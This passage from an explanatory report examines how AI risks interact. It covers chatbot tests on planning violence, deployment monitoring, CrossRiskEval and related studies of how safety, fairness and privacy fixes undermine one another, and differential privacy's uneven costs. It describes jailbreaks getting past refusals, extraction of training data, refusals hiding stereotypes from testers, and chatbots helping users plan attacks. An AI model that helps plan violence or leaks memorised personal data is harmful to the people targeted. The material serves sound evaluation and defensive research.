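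Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* says the findings seem limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the responses were split evenly, each chatbot gave 72, so ChatGPT's 61% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, or more if answers within a scenario are correlated. Perplexity helped every time, but by the rule of three its true refusal rate could still be about 4%. These margins are too small to explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude.

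A more serious question is what the test counted as help, since it included answers such as maps of a school, which anyone can find, alongside advice on weapons. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Google replied that the test had used an older model, and Meta that it had fixed the problem. The figures therefore describe products from late 2025. But CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, so the general problem remained.

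The 75% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because every scenario involved violence. The daily number of failures would be the failure rate multiplied by the number of dangerous requests per day. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of ChatGPT messages come from people planning attacks, but if it were one in ten million, there would be 300 such messages a day, and at the 61% rate the chatbot would help with about 183 of them.

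A model that helps 61% of the time would almost certainly fail at least one of five suitable test prompts, so sample size can't explain why the companies released chatbots that behaved this way. Either they had not tried requests like these, or they had tried them and judged the answers acceptable.

### What companies learn from deployment

Public release also shows developers failures that no test would have found. In a service that handles 3 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million fault occurs thousands of times daily, and if the company notices the fault, it can correct the model for every user. Grok's users exposed its problem within a day. Likewise, one repair to a shared model can reach all the products built on it.

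All this depends on someone noticing and acting. In September 2025, CCDH's researchers used OpenAI's online form to report the 20 most harmful responses they had got from ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They received no reply to 19 of the reports, according to *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one group are a small sample, and a company might fix a fault without replying. Still, people who get no reply may stop sending reports.

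Monitoring can also fail after it identifies a dangerous user. Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account for breaking its rules. It did not tell the police because it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. Security Management reports that the attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more such cases, but at this volume it would also send officers to many people who had only written a dark story or a bad joke. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reported in December 2026 that a coalition of US prosecutors was pressing AI companies to do more.

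Quick updates can make a model less safe as well as safer. In a presentation for CCDH, Kaun (2026) reports one of its tests on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Harmful content appeared in 53% of responses from the newly released GPT-5, compared with 43% from the older model. Such prompts are only a small part of what people ask, so GPT-5 may have been safer in other ways.

Deployment best reveals failures that someone can see. Everyone can see an insult on X, and a company can search its logs for a jailbreak. Leaks are harder to detect because the person whose number a chatbot gives out is usually not the one using it. Fernando, the Spanish engineer, learned of his leak only because strangers contacted him. Bias is the hardest to detect because a rejected applicant sees one polite refusal and cannot compare it with the letters other people received. An unfair model could therefore screen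 millions of applications without anyone filing an incident report.

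## How the four risks and their fixes affect one another

When a customer gets past the pharmacy chatbot's refusals, the harm depends on what the refusals were blocking, which might be an insult, a stereotype or a stranger's phone number. Something first weakens the refusals, and material the model retained from pretraining then reaches the user. Two of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested followed this sequence, continuing the books only after their safeguards had failed.

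The chance of harm through a chain is the product of its links:

P(harm) = P(refusal bypassed) × P(harmful output, once bypassed)

If one jailbreak attempt in ten gets past a model's refusals, and the model then reveals a phone number from its training data in one answer in fifty, each attempt has a 0.2% chance of leaking the number. Better safeguards reduce how many attempts get past the refusals. Removing the phone number from the training data makes the model less likely to reveal it once an attempt gets through, however skilled the attackers are.

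Refusals can also hide material from testers. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the attack that made ChatGPT output training text. It reports that standard memorisation tests had missed the problem, even though ChatGPT was the least private model in the study.

Refusals can also hide stereotypes. Many bias tests count a refusal as a fair answer, and *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4 refused 98% of the questions on BBQ. The researchers made ten models less likely to refuse by changing their internal activity, then asked them which group best fitted a description. Llama 3.1 8B named Americans as strong job candidates about nine times as often as it would have if it had chosen evenly among the groups, and Black people as likely reoffenders between five and six times as often. This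 change to the model probably didn't create these preferences, since it hardly affected the model's scores on the ordinary version of BBQ. But a forced choice can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its strength.

Refusals on different subjects seem to be partly connected. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when a small Mistral model learned to stop refusing one category of requests, labelled "safety", its refusals in that category fell from 94% to 37%. Its refusals also fell from 97% to 40% on bias and from 28% to 10% on privacy, but only from 100% to 97% on toxicity.

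Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also release memorised text, but researchers dispute how much, and nobody has measured it properly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on one author's books could reproduce up to 85–90% of other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure because the study counted any match of five words, where the field usually requires about 37, and pooled 100 attempts at every excerpt. The study's prompts also contained detailed summaries that could give away the wording, and it had no control books from outside the training data. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text.

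### The CrossRiskEval study

A fix for one risk can also make another worse. Meng, Cong and colleagues built a test called CrossRiskEval to measure this in *From Defender to Devil?* (2025). The first version, published in October 2025, covered 14 repaired models, and they have since expanded it to 32. They trained 18 of these by applying six fixes to each of three small models, and downloaded the other 14 from the developers of the fixes.

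Each model received nine scores, both before and after the fix. The nine scores form a risk vector, in which a higher number is always worse.

| Area | What the three scores measure |
|---|---|
| Safety | Helping with misuse; refusing harmless requests; toxicity |
| Fairness | Failing to recognise stereotypes; agreeing with them; answering questions that invite them |
| Privacy | Judging privacy breaches differently from people; answering direct requests for private information; completing real email addresses |

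They then calculated the relative change in the six scores outside the area that the fix was meant to improve:

change = (average after − average before) / average before × 100%

Each average covers five runs. Meng and colleagues call a statistically significant increase in risk a conflict and a significant decrease a synergy. They left out 26 comparisons in which the risk started at 5% or less and changed by less than five percentage points, because even a tiny change from such a low starting point can be large in relative terms.

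Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant side effect, with 83 conflicts and 45 synergies. In the 18 models that the team trained, the side effects depended heavily on the kind of fix:

| Fix aimed at | Effect on | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |
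| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |

Fairness fixes did the most damage, particularly to privacy. Safety fixes reduced stereotyping more often than they increased it. The downloaded models did worse overall, with 41 conflicts and eight synergies. None of the synergies came from a fairness fix.

A count of conflicts treats large and trivial increases alike. One fairness fix made Google's Gemma 2 2B answer 26% of direct requests for private information, up from 2%, and raised its misuse score from 0.19 to 0.30. Other increases were statistically significant but tiny, such as a rise from 0.415 to 0.424 in agreement with stereotypes. The totals may also be slightly off, because Meng and colleagues don't seem to have applied their exclusion rule consistently. They count a fall from 2.4% to 1.6% as a synergy.

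The same fix can also have opposite effects on different models. A privacy fix called NPO raised misuse by 35% in Llama 3.2 1B but lowered it by 12% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 16% in Gemma. Developers therefore can't rely on tests of a fix on other models.

None of the 18 models lost more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, so general damage doesn't explain the side effects. To check whether retraining of any kind might be responsible, the team took four of the conflicts and gave the original models a similar amount of training on school mathematics instead. The affected risk fell in two cases, so ordinary retraining can't explain the harm there. In the other two, it rose about a third as much as it had with the fix, so retraining may explain part of the harm.

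### What direct questions missed

The results for one version of Mistral 7B trained to resist jailbreaks show how a fix can look harmless in a simple test.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answering direct requests for private information | 0 | 0 |
| Completing real email addresses | 0.338 | 0.541 |
| Answering questions that invite stereotypes | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 0.191 | 0.488 |

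An auditor who asked only direct questions would have found no change, because the two direct-question scores count refusals and the model was already refusing every such question. The other two tests use prompts that less obviously call for a refusal, such as an unfinished sentence containing a person's name and the words "the email address of". Safety training may therefore leave the same information accessible through other kinds of prompts.

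The email result may reflect better guessing rather than more memorisation, because the prompts included real names and addresses from the same company as examples. This alternative explanation doesn't apply to the rise in agreement with stereotypes.

### Neurons that affect two risks

Meng and colleagues looked for a cause in seven cases where fixing one risk changed another. For each risk, they found the neurons that contributed most to a word that signals it, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request. They then turned each neuron that mattered for both risks up and down. In every case, they found between 30 and 185 neurons whose adjustment lowered one risk while raising the other. A fix that adjusts such a neuron to improve privacy could make misuse worse.

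In Llama 3.2 1B, they found 83 of these neurons behind the conflict between the NPO privacy fix and misuse. Returning the neurons to their earlier activity undid 95% of the rise in the probability of "Sure", while restoring randomly chosen neurons had no such effect. In the other four conflicts, the figure ranged from 22% to 84%. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the conflicts, although the probability of one word is a crude measure of misuse.

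The team then retrained the fixes with these neurons' parameters frozen at their original values. Misuse in the Llama model rose from 0.37 to 0.42, compared with 0.50 without freezing. Freezing reduced the side effect by at least 35% in all five conflicts they tried, and the fixes still met their original targets. Freezing is only a partial remedy, because a developer has to discover the conflict first and repeat the analysis for each model. The reported results cover only general knowledge and the two risks in each conflict, so freezing could have made a third risk worse.

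### How far the results generalise

All 32 models are open and have 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the study left out the input and output filters used in commercial chatbots. Newer and larger models may be less affected. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety instructions in the prompt could increase bias in older models such as Llama 2 7B, while Llama 3 8B and 70B seemed more robust.

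The scores are also only proxies for harm. The fairness scores don't compare a model's output with its training data, so they measure stereotyping rather than bias amplification. The toxicity score comes from Perspective API and shares its faults, but it accounts for only 21 of the 166 comparisons, so those faults can't explain most of the side effects. A bigger weakness is that the five runs repeat only the test, using the same trained model each time. A significant result therefore shows that one repaired model differs from the original, but training with the same fix again might give a different result.

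Independent researchers had found similar side effects earlier. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, gave four models of up to seven billion parameters preference training on general examples of helpful and harmless answers. Agreement with stereotypes rose by an average of 150%, and privacy leakage by 12%, with almost no net change in toxicity. They suspect that the training taught the models to agree with users. This may explain why CrossRiskEval's safety fixes, which targeted harmful answers more narrowly, usually had the opposite effect on stereotypes. (The leakage test asked models to reveal secrets from earlier in the conversation, so it measured context leakage.)

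Companies often apply one fix after another, and the second can undo the first. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested 144 ordered pairs of fixes on six models and measured

share undone = increase in the first risk after the second fix / reduction achieved by the first fix

If a fairness fix cuts a bias score from 0.50 to 0.30 and a later safety fix raises it to 0.36, the safety fix has undone 30% of the fairness fix. In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second fix worked but weakened the first. Fairness fixes were weakened most often, in 30 of 48 pairs. One kind of safety training undid 30% to 72% of a particular fairness fix in each of the six models. The order of the fixes can also matter. In Llama 3.2 1B, a privacy fix undid 31% of an earlier safety fix, but in the reverse order, the safety fix slightly improved privacy.

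### Toxicity filters and minority groups

Researchers first noticed some of these conflicts in much older systems. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes how toxicity detectors linked features of African American English to toxicity, so moderators who relied on them suppressed Black authors more often. Similarly, a detector trained on text where a minority group's name appears mostly in insults may flag people from that group who are only describing themselves.

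A developer who uses such a detector to clean up a language model passes the detector's error on to the model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxified models became worse at understanding and writing African American English, and tended to avoid mentioning minority groups. Speakers of the dialect might have to switch to standard English to get a useful answer.

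*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) confirmed the effect a few months later. Even before detoxification, the model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, so it gave a typical token in the first group less than half the probability it gave one in the second. Detoxification widened the gap. These findings predate modern chatbots, and they don't prove that filtering caused the dialect prejudice that Törnberg found in 19 newer models.

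### Who pays for differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training record, can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that accuracy fell much more for under-represented groups. One of the models tested, which classified faces by gender, became much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones.

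They traced this to the two steps of DP-SGD, which shortens large gradients and then adds noise. Suppose 95 common records each push the model by 1 unit, and five unusual records, which the model still gets wrong, each push it by 10. The unusual records supply 50 of the 145 units, or about a third. If the software shortens every push to at most 1, they supply only five of 100. The noise then obscures their combined signal more easily than the larger signal from the common records.

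*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 for an under-represented one. On two sets of population data, however, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy, so group size isn't the only cause of the disparity. *SoK* (2023), a survey, describes an alternative to DP-SGD called PATE that produced smaller disparities at similar levels of privacy.

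The groups that lose accuracy may also get weaker privacy protection. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), groups with lower accuracy generally had weaker privacy guarantees. A higher ε means less protection, and on one dataset of face images, ε was 35% higher for the group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

Most of these experiments used image classifiers or tables of personal data, but the problem also appears in language models. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning with differential privacy increased gender, racial and religious bias compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding counterfactual examples, such as copies of sentences with the genders swapped, reduced the extra gender bias. A hospital that needs differential privacy might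 therefore be able to keep it and address the added bias separately.

### Testing every risk after each fix

A company that fixes one failure should rerun its tests for all the others, using the same prompts as before. If the pharmacy's supplier trains the chatbot to stop assuming that nurses are women, it should also check whether the new version gives out more phone numbers. The tests should include extraction attempts and indirect prompts as well as direct questions. The company should report results separately for each dialect and group, since an average can hide worse results for a small group. A supplier that applies several fixes needs to test after each one, or it won't know which fix caused a problem.

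More tests also mean more false alarms. If nine independent scores are each tested at a 5% significance threshold and none has really changed, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. A test with a surprising result is worth repeating before the company abandons a useful fix.

The results should stay side by side. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 models, including commercial ones with their filters on, and gave each nine scores and an overall average. Here higher is better:

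| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 51.4 | 90.2 |
| Privacy | 91.1 | 69.4 |
| Overall average of nine scores | 78.0 | 81.8 |

The 21.7-point drop in privacy lowers the average by only 2.4 points, and the gain in jailbreak resistance more than offsets this. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that stronger safeguards caused the privacy loss. Across all the models, privacy scores correlated only weakly with most of the others, so a buyer can't infer privacy from them.

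Giving the scores different weights doesn't solve the problem, because customers need different things. Deniz and colleagues ranked the top 15 models for six kinds of user, such as a hospital or a programmer, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places. The pharmacy could instead set a minimum for each score and reject any update that falls below one, however much its other scores improve.
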